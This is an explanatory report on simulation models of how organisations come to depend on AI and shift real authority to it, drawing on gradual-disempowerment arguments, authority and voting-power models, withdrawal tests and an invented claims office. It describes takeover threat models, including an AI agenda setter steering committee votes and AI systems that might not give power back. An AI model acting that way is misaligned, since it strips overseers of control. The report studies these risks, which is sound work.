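# Simulating how deployment incentives make organisations depend on AI and shift decisions to it

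## What these simulations model, and the kinds of model in use

Insurers, banks, hospitals and public offices increasingly use AI systems for work their own staff used to do, and some let AI systems make decisions too. A small body of research uses simulation to study where this leads. The researchers write equations or computer programs that describe how people and organisations hand over tasks, lose practice, copy one another and react to mistakes, then run them over a number of simulated years. They mostly want to know whether an organisation that has handed over much of its work could still take it back.

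Delegation means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision, and the level of delegation is the share of tasks handled this way. Dependency is how much performance would fall, and how long recovery would take, if the AI system became unavailable. Delegation can be high while dependency is low. For example, a taxi driver with thirty years' experience may follow the satnav on every trip and lose very little when it breaks. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision, while real authority is actual influence over which decision is made, regardless of who approves it.

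### The argument behind the simulations

The broadest statement of the worry is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025 and also presented at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Earlier accounts of AI catastrophe usually had AI systems seizing control in a short time, but the argument Kulveit and colleagues make requires no seizure or plot.

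1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and sources of judgement.
2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people in most of these roles.
3. Organisations that give the roles to AI systems outcompete those that do not, so the handover continues even where nobody wants the end result.
4. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to heed them.
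5. Influence lost in the economy weakens people's hold on the state and on culture, and the other way round, until they cannot realistically win it back.

For the third step, CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, imagines a hammer maker whose owner would rather keep the workers. But a rival buys robots and customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must buy robots too or close. For the fourth step, Kulveit offered CBS News a comparison with oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because their rulers can do without most citizens' taxes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly describe firms and armies handing control to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", and emphasise how hard this is to reverse. In their account, once AI systems set the pace of business, a firm needs more AI just to keep up.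 Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the AI off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

Simulations can examine only part of this argument. They can address the third step and the fifth step's claim that people lose the means of reversal, because both are causal claims about how competing organisations behave. The second step is a forecast about technology, which a modeller enters as an assumption and varies. The first and fourth steps are also causal claims, but the evidence for them lies in political history. If a modeller writes in a rule that governments listen less as they need people less, the results will reproduce that rule.

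A simulation also has to show more than rising delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and the delegate. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose this influence and never regain a realistic means of restoring it. The simulated people therefore have to try to take the work back at some point in the run, and the modeller has to check whether they succeed. No simulation can settle which kinds of influence matter, because that is a value judgement.

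Critics have found the economic part of the argument weak. The commentary *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that people may stop earning wages, but notes that some will still own capital and draw a large income from it. It puts these owners at a small fraction of humanity, which does not settle what happens to everyone else. People can also own a firm without being able to run it. In the follow-up post *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), Raymond D, one of Kulveit's co-authors, warns that readers had reduced the paper's argument to competition and might therefore think that controlling competition would solve the problem. Technology can lead people into self-destructive habits even without competition, as some drugs do. This is a reason to run the simulation at least once with competition switched off.

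### An invented claims office

The running example is a fictional insurance claims office, and all its numbers are invented. Its sixty adjusters, the staff who decide whether and how much to pay, each settle twenty claims a week, for a total of 1,200.

In the first year, the office brings in an AI system that drafts a decision on every claim, and an adjuster edits and signs each draft. In the second year, the system also ranks the claims from clearly payable to doubtful, and adjusters approve the payable ones quickly so they can spend their time on the doubtful ones. In the third year, it decides all claims below a set sum, and customers get their money the same day. Adjusters now see only the large claims, the appeals and a weekly sample. The office has not replaced the adjusters who left over the three years, and twenty-five remain.

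Nobody did anything foolish along the way, and the head of claims has the same formal authority as at the start. But if the AI system failed, twenty-five adjusters working at the old pace would settle only 500 of the week's 1,200 claims, and the backlog would grow by 700 a week until the office found more people. This estimate is optimistic, because anyone hired after the first year has never decided a claim without a draft to start from.

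Real practitioners expect to follow a similar path. Nearly all of those quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treat a "human in the loop" as today's default, and many foresee a "human on the loop", who oversees the system without directly controlling it. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, looked forward to being able to "incrementally release the human" as confidence builds. These are expectations, which are weaker evidence than a record of what firms did. Some organisations also can't follow this path fully. In the defence case among the interviews, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the technology gets.

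### Why a verbal argument is not enough

A feedback loop is a chain of effects through which a change ends up strengthening or weakening itself. Modellers call the loop reinforcing if it strengthens the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a howl. They call it balancing if it counteracts the change, as a thermostat does with temperature.

The claims office has both reinforcing and balancing loops. Adjusters who work from drafts get less practice, become slower and less confident on their own, and so rely more on the drafts. In 1983 Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less able its operator is to step in when it matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies of skill loss, weaker vigilance and over-reliance which suggest that the same happens with AI agents. In a second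 reinforcing loop, the insurer uses its savings to lower premiums, rivals automate in response, and the insurer has to automate further. In the balancing loops, customers appeal wrongly refused claims, a month of bad press leads the head of claims to restore human review (a person checking the system's output), and the supply of easy claims runs out.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only reinforcing feedback loops. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people who see what is happening organise, resist and change course, so that paths branch or turn back. A simulation with only reinforcing loops will run away every time, so that result teaches us nothing. However, Jedlička does not show that balancing loops, such as this resistance, would prevent catastrophe, which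 depends as much on their timing as on their strength.

Timing is where words give out. The office sees its savings within a month, while an appeal may take a year to come back and skill fades over several years. One can say that delegation breeds delegation and that complaints hold it back, and the sentence will fit an office that settles down as well as one that automates nearly everything. A little arithmetic separates them. Let $x_t$ be the number of percentage points by which delegation rises in quarter $t$. Suppose each point brings 1.1 further points in the next quarter, through lost practice and price competition, and that complaints take 0.3 points off. Then

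$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t - 0.3\,x_t = 0.8\,x_t .$$

A first rise of 5 points leads to 4 more, then 3.2, and so on, and the total settles at 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 points. Now let complaints take a year longer to have their effect:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t - 0.3\,x_{t-4} .$$

Both loops are as strong as before, but delegation now climbs by about 50 points over a little more than two years before it begins to fall. An office that started at 20 per cent passes 70 per cent, and by the time the correction arrives, it may have let go the people who could have done the work.

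Epstein (2008) argues in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, but one with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. Writing the model down lets other people change an assumed value and see what happens, though it doesn't make the model right.

### How a process gets stuck

Four more ideas describe where such a process can end up. Bistability means that two lasting outcomes are possible under the same conditions, and which one occurs depends on the starting point. For example, people wash up in a shared office kitchen when it is clean and leave their cups when it is dirty, so either state can last for years with the same people using it.

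The basin boundary separates starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other. For a claims office, the starting point might be a combination of adjusters' skill and the level of delegation. Two offices with the same AI system and almost the same staff could reach different outcomes if they started on opposite sides of the boundary.

Hysteresis means that restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. A motorway jam forms when traffic passes a certain density, but dissolves only when the density falls well below that point. Similarly, adjusters who checked every draft when the error rate was 5 per cent may stop checking when it falls to 2 per cent and not start again when it returns to 5.

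Lock-in is a state that persists after the conditions that caused it have gone. Most keyboards, for example, still use a layout that dates from mechanical typewriters, though the typewriters themselves have gone. The claims office is locked in if it bought the AI system because it was cheap and keeps paying for it after the price has tripled. Slow recovery is easy to mistake for lock-in. If retraining adjusters takes three years and the simulation stops after two, the modeller will report lock-in even though the office was only slow to recover.

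### Six kinds of model

The simplest kind of model is a pair of equations for one typical user. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) track two quantities, the user's skill and the share of tasks the user delegates. The model is simple enough for them to prove that two lasting outcomes exist and to describe the boundary between them in general, whereas a computer simulation covers only the cases someone runs. But the user has no colleagues, employer or competitors, and Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative, without calibrating it to real behaviour. Such a model is the right choice for asking whether one particular feedback loop alone can produce two outcomes.

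System dynamics models track accumulated quantities and the flows that change them. In a claims office, the backlog grows as claims arrive and shrinks as adjusters settle them, while the pool of experienced adjusters grows as juniors learn and shrinks as people leave. These models suit a single organisation with long delays, particularly one whose records give little beyond totals. However, they treat everyone in a pool as average. An office where half the adjusters are excellent and half have lost their skills looks identical to one where all are middling, although the two would fare very differently if the AI system failed.

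Agent-based models follow many individuals or firms, each with its own state and rules. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, show what that adds by taking one process through several forms. They begin with the Bass model, an equation of 1969 for the spread of a new product:

$$f(t) = [\,p + q\,F(t)\,]\,[\,1 - F(t)\,]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of people who have adopted, $f(t)$ is the rate of new adoption, $p$ is the influence of advertising and the media, and $q$ is the influence of other adopters. With the baseline values in *Too Human to Model*, $p$ = 0.01 and $q$ = 0.15, adoption starts at 1 per cent of the population a year and is 4.25 per cent a year when half have adopted. The agent-based version gives each person neighbours. Each year, a person who has not adopted does so with probability $p$ or, if not, with probability $q$ times the share of neighbours who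 have adopted. Someone with four adopters among ten neighbours has about a 7 per cent chance of adopting that year, and someone with none has a 1 per cent chance. Adoption can spread quickly through one cluster of offices and barely reach another for years, which the equation cannot show.

That makes agent-based models the natural choice when it matters who copies whom, or when organisations differ a lot. They need more rules, each with a number to set, and many repeated runs to average out chance. In both versions of the Bass model, people adopt but never stop, so a modeller who applies it unchanged to AI dependence rules out reversal.

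Game-theoretic models give each firm a choice and a payoff that depends on what the others choose. Suppose two insurers earn 10 each if both keep their human adjusters. If only one automates, it earns 12 and the other earns 6. If both automate, they earn 8 each. Each insurer earns 2 more by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate and earn 8 instead of 10. A charge of more than 2 on automation would make keeping the adjusters the better choice. Few kinds of model are better suited to questions about competition or regulation. But the firms in a simple game know all the payoffs and reach the answer at once, so the model leaves out habit, ignorance and the passage of time, which account for most of what makes automation hard to reverse.

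A language-model agent is a simulated participant whose choices come from a large language model. Zeng and colleagues imagine rebuilding the Bass model with a hundred of them, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony, and find problems at every stage. Conversations last minutes, but each step of the model covers a year. Left alone, the agents chat, but if they are told to count how many friends have adopted, they don't need to talk at all. Stony has to stay in character while also changing believably over decades. The simulation produces a large amount of text but has no parameter like $q$ to adjust. This was a thought experiment from mid-2025, and stronger language models should handle memory and character better, but the lack of such a parameter has little to do with how capable the language model is.

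Zeng and colleagues would reserve language-model agents for cases where the wording matters and the interaction runs in natural time. One example is testing whether a supervisor's memo persuades adjusters to overrule more drafts. Raymond D thinks groups of AI systems that deal with one another will also matter in their own right. In simulations of these groups, language-model agents are examples of the systems being studied rather than stand-ins for people.

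The last kind of model is a role-playing exercise, in which managers, adjusters and regulators act out the process for a day. They bring office politics, real judgement and moves that no modeller had written in. The exercise is useful for rehearsing a failure or finding what a computer model has left out. However, it gives few runs, and the players know that nothing is at stake. Their skills also don't fade in a day, so the organiser has to impose skill loss as a rule.

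### What a model is for

The choice of model also depends on its purpose, and each purpose needs its own test. Epstein lists sixteen reasons to build a model besides prediction, but four purposes cover most of the work on AI dependence. The last column of the table gives Zeng and colleagues' view of how well language-model agents serve each of the four. Their "theoretical exposition" is called "exploring" here, and their "social learning" is called "training".

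| Purpose | A question about the claims office | The test | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Why did adjusters stop editing drafts in the second year? | The model reproduces the office's records through mechanisms known to exist, and does so better than rival explanations | Weak |
| Exploring | Could the office become unable to go back even if no rival automates? | The result survives large changes in the numbers and in the rules | Mixed |
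| Predicting | What share of claims will the AI system decide in two years? | The forecast matches data the modeller had not seen, more than once | Mixed |
| Training | Would the managers notice a failing system in time? | Players do better afterwards on a case they have not met | Strong |

A model that passes one test may still fail the others. In Epstein's example, plate tectonics explains earthquakes but cannot be used to predict the day of the next one. Predicting what happens to people is especially hard. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) describes a challenge in which 160 teams used a common dataset to predict how children's lives would turn out. Their methods differed widely, but their predictions were similar and barely more accurate than a simple baseline.

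Exploration needs less evidence and supports a weaker conclusion. The economist Thomas Schelling used a simple model to show that neighbourhoods can become sharply segregated even if residents have only mild preferences about who lives next door. *Modeling Social Systems* treats this as an exploration of what could happen in a different world. Schelling's model refuted the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice, but it did not show what had caused segregation in any actual city. Huang and Vishnoi's result is also exploratory.

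Readers tend to mistake a simulation of a mechanism for a forecast when its results are plotted by year. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a system dynamics model to show how delayed feedback could lead to a collapse in world population. It stated that the curves were not exact predictions for any particular year, but the public took them as a forecast and critics attacked them as one.

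## Defining and measuring dependency and authority

A simulation of AI dependence has to record delegation, authority and dependency as separate variables. Delegation is the easiest to count, but it can't stand in for the other two, as two invented insurers show. At the first, an AI system settles 90 per cent of claims, but the claims managers still control the decisions because they wrote the rules, revise them every month and test them against files they have decided themselves. At the second, the AI system only drafts decisions and an adjuster signs each one, but usually within a minute and without opening the file, so the insurer has hardly any influence over what it pays.

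Neither description covers dependency. The first insurer may have let go everyone who could settle a claim by hand, in which case it controls the system but cannot settle claims without it.

### Formal and real authority

Economists separated the right to decide from influence over the decision long before AI systems drafted claims. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) starts from familiar cases, such as a board that approves whatever its executives propose. In the paper's model, a boss has formal authority over a choice between projects, and a subordinate recommends one. The boss learns the projects' values with probability $E$, and the subordinate learns them with probability $e$. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves the recommendation, because a project picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate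 therefore has real authority over a share $(1-E)\,e$ of the decisions.

The boss decides how hard to look by weighing the gain against the cost:

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g'(E)$$

Here $B$ is the profit from her preferred project, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's preferred project, and $g'(E)$ is the added burden of looking slightly harder. She gains less by checking as the subordinate becomes better informed or its recommendations come closer to what she wants.

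If an AI drafting system takes the subordinate's place and the cost of looking is $g(E) = BE^2/2$, then $E = 1-\alpha e$. With a mediocre system ($e$ = 0.6, $\alpha$ = 0.7), the head of claims is informed about 58 per cent of decisions, and the system has real authority over 25 per cent. With an excellent one ($e$ = $\alpha$ = 0.95), she is informed about 10 per cent, and the system has real authority over 86 per cent. Real authority can therefore shift to the system through her sensible choices, without any rule change, laziness or deception.

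A boss who is overloaded with subordinates or must decide quickly investigates less before approving each proposal. Aghion and Tirole find a benefit in this, since subordinates show more initiative when the boss is unlikely to overrule them. A drafting system that processes every file the same way whether or not anyone checks it offers no such benefit, so the organisation has only the time saved to weigh against the loss of control.

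Two adjustments make the model more useful for studying AI dependence. First, the effort needed to check a file should rise as adjusters' skill falls, because those who no longer practise will find files harder to judge. Dependency then feeds back into authority. The second is to include decisions that take effect before anyone reviews them. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who lets the subordinate act but can reverse the result at a cost, and so reverses it only when the loss exceeds that cost. If reopening a claim costs the office £50, every error that loses less than £50 will stand, although the head of claims has the formal authority to correct it.

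People can also lose real authority without the AI system gaining it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, gives an example in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves a commitment based on it. Each step is competent, but assumptions and doubts drop out along the way, leaving the executive without the grounds needed to judge the commitment. Hill offers a theory without data, but it gives modellers a reason not to set the AI system's share of authority at one minus the human share.

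*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests, as a question for research, that machine outputs can also acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules. For example, an office might require adjusters to justify every override in writing but let them approve a draft with one click. Adjusters would then accept more drafts, regardless of quality.

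To add all this up for a whole office, a modeller needs to weight decisions by importance. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define a decision-maker's "control mass" as the product of four quantities: how many decisions it makes in a given time, their average impact, the number of places where each takes effect, and the share that takes effect without any substantive reversal from outside. The definition is useful without the theorems they build on it, which have loose proofs.

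Suppose the claims office in its third year receives 900 small claims a week averaging £400 and 300 large ones averaging £5,000. The AI system decides the small claims alone, so it handles 75 per cent of the claims but 19 per cent of the money. If adjusters begin signing half the large claims unread, the AI system's share of the money rises to 60 per cent, while the recorded level of delegation stays at 75 per cent.

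### Counting decisive coalitions

In a committee no single member decides, so real authority belongs to combinations of members. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, model this case for the American research organisation RAND using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) gives the standard definition: if everyone in the coalition prefers one option to another, the joint ranking places that option higher, whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

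Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, here meaning the number of people and AI systems in them. A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to choose three members from five. If $k$ seats pass to AI systems, the number of those coalitions that are wholly human falls to the number of ways to choose three people from the remaining $5-k$.

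| Seats held by AI systems | Wholly human coalitions | Mixed | Wholly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The number of wholly human coalitions falls most when the danger is smallest. Giving the first seat to an AI system removes six of the ten, but the four remaining people can still easily outvote it, though they have less room to disagree among themselves. Once AI systems hold two seats, the three remaining people must be unanimous or win an AI vote. Giving AI systems a third seat removes only one more human coalition, but people can then no longer decide anything on their own.

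Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose influence, and each affects the metrics differently. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles. If two of the five members leave and nobody replaces them, the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two, because two votes out of three are enough. These coalitions remain wholly human, so measuring only their composition would not show the change.

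The second pathway is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Suppose the committee keeps its five people and adds two AI seats. A majority now needs four votes, and only 5 of the 35 minimal coalitions include no AI. The minimal coalitions are larger than before, which on its own would suggest that power had spread more widely.

The third is agenda control, in which an AI system influences which options reach the people who decide. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, since people never learn of the options the AI system left out. Suppose an AI system cuts twenty possible suppliers to a shortlist of three, and five people then choose one by majority vote. Counting coalitions at the final vote would show no change, because the ten three-person coalitions that can win are still all human.

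The answer is different if we count coalitions over the whole procedure. To secure a particular supplier, three committee members must vote for it and the AI system must have shortlisted it. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of three committee members and the AI system, so the number of wholly human coalitions has dropped from ten to zero. The AI system can also exclude any supplier by itself. The metrics can therefore detect agenda control, provided the modeller treats shortlisting as part of the decision. However, they measure the AI system's power and not how it uses that power, which does the committee little harm if the shortlist contains the three suppliers the committee would have liked best.

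An agenda setter that can respond after each vote has even more power. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a setter who has no vote but may propose a replacement for the current policy in each of several rounds. A small example shows how this works. Three committee members rank suppliers A, B and C as follows:

- Ana prefers A, then B, then C.
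- Ben prefers B, then C, then A.
- Cleo prefers C, then A, then B.

The committee currently uses A and will hold two votes. The operator has set the AI system to favour B, then C, then A. In the first vote, the AI system proposes B. The members know that if they keep A, it will propose C in the second vote, and C will beat A. Their choice is therefore between B and C, so Ana and Ben vote for B, even though Ana and Cleo, a majority, would rather have kept A. Ali and colleagues prove that the setter, here the AI system, has dictatorial power when preferences are "manipulable", as they are in this example, because from any other outcome the setter can find a change that a majority also wants. Their result assumes that everyone's preferences are known. The setter has less power if it can only offer a single shortlist.

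All three pathways can lead towards a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, which Moon and Boudreaux call a formal end state. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) describes the same structure as one where the winning coalitions are one particular group and every larger group that contains it. If that group has only one member, that member is a dictator.

This condition alone does not distinguish rule by AI from an unusually cautious human committee. Five people who act only when they all agree also have a single minimal coalition, consisting of all five, so the modeller must also check the coalition's members. Meeting the condition also does not make the state permanent. Boudreaux gives RAND three further reasons why people might be unable to return to making decisions themselves: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it,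 and removing systems embedded in many institutions would be costly. The last two concern dependency, which coalition counts do not measure. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations set minimum levels of human participation and test whether they could restore human decision-making.

Applying the counts to an actual organisation requires considering which members vote together. If both AI seats on the five-member committee run the same model, they may always vote alike. They would then need only one person's vote for a majority, while the three people would all have to agree to outvote them. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) develops a measure of voting power that accounts for such blocs, and notes that no single measure suits every purpose.

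Concentrated power also predates AI. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals in Compound and Uniswap, two online organisations whose members vote on how to run them. As few as three to five voters could decide most of the votes. A small minimal coalition (the smallest group that can decide a vote) is therefore evidence about AI's effect only if it was larger before the AI system was introduced.

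Dominance in one vote may not extend to others. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) looks for the smallest coalition that can force every vote its members take part in, including votes in subcommittees. In its example of a university's arts and humanities council, only the whole council can do this.

### Withdrawing the AI system

The direct way to measure dependency is to take the AI system away and see what happens. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, built an agent-based testbed for this. Each of its 1,000 simulated workers has six skills, scored from 0 to 1. A worker who does a task alone improves the skills it calls for:

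$$s_{\text{new}} = s + 0.05\,(1-s)\,r$$

Here $s$ is the skill and $r$ is how much of it the task requires. With AI assistance the rate drops from 0.05 to 0.00105, so the same task builds about 1/48 as much skill. Repeated reliance on AI also reduces skill.

The workers start without AI, then use it, and finally use it on a harder mix of tasks. At intervals the program switches the AI off and measures unaided performance, $Q_H$. The drift rate is the change in $Q_H$ between consecutive measurements, divided by the time between them. Other probes add complications to familiar tasks or use unfamiliar ones, because a worker may still handle routine tasks while losing the ability to adapt.

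Workers who always used the AI ended with very little skill, but their average drift rate was −0.0004, with a standard deviation of 0.0039 across twenty runs. That is indistinguishable from the 0.0001 of workers who barely used it. Di Santi and Florida averaged over a window at the end of each run, when the heavy users probably had little skill left to lose. A drift rate measured that late can be close to zero even after skill has collapsed, so the modeller should also compare unaided performance with its level before the AI arrived.

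Their "dependency ratio" has a different problem, because it leaves out how well the person performs alone. It divides the AI's performance when working alone, $Q_A$, by the performance of person and AI together, $Q_{HA}$. In their illustration, a technician diagnoses 70 per cent of faults correctly, the AI 80 per cent and the two together 92 per cent, so the ratio is 0.80/0.92, or 0.87. If the technician's score were 40 per cent, the ratio would still be 0.87, although losing the AI would lower accuracy by 52 percentage points instead of 22. In one set of simulations, the ratio was highest, at 1.48, for the workers who used AI least, because their combined performance was well below what the AI could do alone. Di Santi and Florida interpret values above 1 as a sign of poor integration. The ratio therefore does not measure dependency as this report defines it.

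A measure closer to that definition is the proportional fall in performance on withdrawal:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{Q_{HA}-Q_H}{Q_{HA}}$$

For the technician, the figure is 24 per cent, but it would be 57 per cent with the lower unaided score. It should be reported with a recovery time.

Everyday output may not reveal either. In the basic version of the testbed, a worker who uses the AI produces the AI's result, so lost skill makes no difference until the AI is off. Adjusters who pass drafts on unread resemble this version. In an extended version, the result is $Q_A + k\,Q_H Q_A$, where $k$ sets how much the worker's own skill adds. With $Q_A$ = 0.7 and $k$ = 0.5, a fall in unaided performance $Q_H$ from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers assisted performance from 0.91 to 0.77. Skill loss among adjusters who edit drafts should therefore show up in the office's error rate, because their work resembles the extended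 version.

In a simulation, unlike in an actual office, the modeller can copy the complete state at any date, switch the AI off in one copy and leave it on in the other. The copy without AI has to run long enough for people to hire, retrain and reorganise, because a one-day window measures the initial fall in performance but not the recovery.

In the claims office's third year, the number of claims handled each week initially falls by 58 per cent, from 1,200 to 500. If the office can add five competent adjusters every four weeks, it needs 28 weeks to get back to sixty. By then 11,200 claims have piled up, more than nine weeks' work. Sixty adjusters can only keep pace with new claims, so the backlog will remain unless the office hires more people or pays overtime. The modeller should therefore say whether recovery means restoring the old pace or also clearing the backlog.

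### Indicators and how they mislead

An auditor of a real organisation can rarely switch the AI off, and so has to rely on the organisation's records. Boudreaux suggests watching trends in how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's decision-making authority is. Measuring agenda control and dependency requires two more indicators, and each of the five can mislead.

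| Indicator | What it might warn of | How it misleads | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers have stopped thinking for themselves | It also falls when the drafts improve | Insert known errors and count how many reviewers catch |
| Time per decision | Review has become a formality | The average rises if the AI takes over the easy cases | Compare cases of the same kind |
| Scope of AI decisions | Authority is passing to the AI | A count treats trivial and serious decisions alike | Weight decisions by impact and by how often people reverse them |
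| Share of options set by AI | People choose from a menu they did not write | The AI may list exactly what people would have listed | Have someone draw up an independent list for a random sample |
| Time to restore manual work | The organisation depends on the AI | A paper estimate may assume that trained staff are available | Run an unannounced drill with ordinary staff and some unfamiliar cases |

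The override rate doesn't show what share of an AI system's errors people catch, though it is probably the most tempting of these measures because many systems log it automatically. For example, adjusters in two offices might each overrule 1 per cent of drafts. In one office, the AI system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the adjusters catch every error. In the other, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time and they catch a tenth of the errors. If an auditor inserts a hundred wrong drafts into each office's work, the adjusters in the first should catch nearly all of them and those in the second about ten.

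Both causes can operate at once. In the simplest case of Aghion and Tirole's model, $\alpha$ is also the chance that boss and subordinate prefer the same project, so the boss overrules a share $E(1-\alpha)$ of recommendations. With the two drafting systems described earlier, that share falls from 17 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Disagreements are six times rarer and the head of claims is six times less likely to notice one, but the log records only the combined thirty-six-fold fall.

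Aghion and Tirole also point out that a subordinate who expects the boss to reject a project may never propose it. A count of overrulings therefore has to allow for self-censorship. Something similar happens with an AI system when its developer tunes it on past overrides until it drafts only what adjusters will accept. Overrides then become rare because the adjusters' judgement prevails, even though the low count seems to show that decisions have shifted to the AI.

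Average time per decision can rise even when people spend less time on comparable decisions. Suppose that before the AI system arrived, the office's adjusters spent one hour on each of 900 small claims and five hours on each of 300 large ones, an average of two hours. In the third year they see only the large claims and spend three hours on each. The average has risen by 50 per cent, although the time spent on each large claim has fallen by 40 per cent.

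The time needed to restore manual work also depends on whether other organisations' systems fail at the same time. An insurer whose system fails alone can borrow adjusters from its rivals or hire them from an agency. If the rivals use the same system and it fails for all of them, they will all need the same adjusters in the same week. A drill at one office cannot test for this, so the simulation has to include the other insurers and a limited supply of trained staff.

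## Modelling one user whose skill and reliance on AI change together

A withdrawal test shows how dependent on AI someone is, but not how they became dependent. The simplest explanation is the feedback loop between lost practice and growing reliance within one person. Huang and Vishnoi express this loop in two equations. Here, the user is an adjuster at the claims office.

### The two equations

The adjuster's skill, $\theta$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well she settles claims without help. Her delegation level, $p$, also runs from 0 to 1. The AI system's skill, $\theta_a$, is on the same scale as hers.

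Skill determines loss, the average penalty for imperfect work. Huang and Vishnoi use $(1-\theta)^2$, so an adjuster with skill 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 on the claims she settles herself, while an AI system with skill 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Her average loss over all her claims is

$$(1-p)(1-\theta)^2 + p\,(1-\theta_a)^2 .$$

Her skill then changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\,\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\,p\,\theta\big].$$

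The term $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ represents learning by practice. It multiplies the share of claims she settles herself by her room for improvement, because she learns from her errors and an expert makes few. The term $\Delta\,p\,\theta$ represents decay by disuse. It multiplies the share she delegates by the skill she has to lose, and the decay rate $\Delta$ sets the weight of disuse relative to practice. The factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical convenience and do not present it as a fact about learning.

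Her delegation level changes at the rate

$$\dot p = \kappa\,p(1-p)\,\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big].$$

The term in brackets is her loss minus the AI system's. She delegates more when the AI system does better than she does, and less when it does worse. The adjustment speed $\kappa$ sets how fast she responds. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, someone who delegates nothing never starts, so the model describes only what happens after adoption. The time unit has no set length, such as a month or a year, until someone fits the model to data. Huang and Vishnoi outline a procedure for doing this.

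As a simplification, $p$ stands for both the adjuster's inclination to rely on AI and the work she actually hands over. This matters when adding workplace rules to the model, because a rule can limit the work people hand over without directly changing their inclination. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) therefore separates the two.

### Why adaptive delegation gives two outcomes

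Suppose first that the office fixes the delegation level. Skill then settles where practice and decay balance:

$$\theta^\infty = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

With $\Delta$ = 2, an adjuster who always delegates 30 per cent of claims ends with skill 0.54, and one who always delegates 90 per cent ends with 0.05. Each delegation level leads to a single skill level, whatever the adjuster's starting skill, so even after heavy delegation, skill recovers if the office lowers delegation.

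Now let the adjuster choose. While she is worse than the AI system, she delegates more, which costs her practice and can leave her further behind. Once she is better than the AI system, she delegates less, practises more and pulls further ahead. This gives two lasting outcomes. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. (The zero comes from a simplification. In the general version, skill decays to a default level that can be above zero.)

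Between them lies a third point where nothing changes. Her skill there equals the AI system's, so she has no reason to alter her delegation, and practice exactly offsets decay:

$$\theta = \theta_a, \qquad p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}$$

With AI skill 0.5 and $\Delta$ = 2, the user's skill at this point is 0.5 and delegation is 1/3. With AI skill 0.8, delegation at the point falls to 0.11. The point is a saddle, which means that skill and delegation can move towards it from some starting values, but a slight deviation sends them away in one of two directions.

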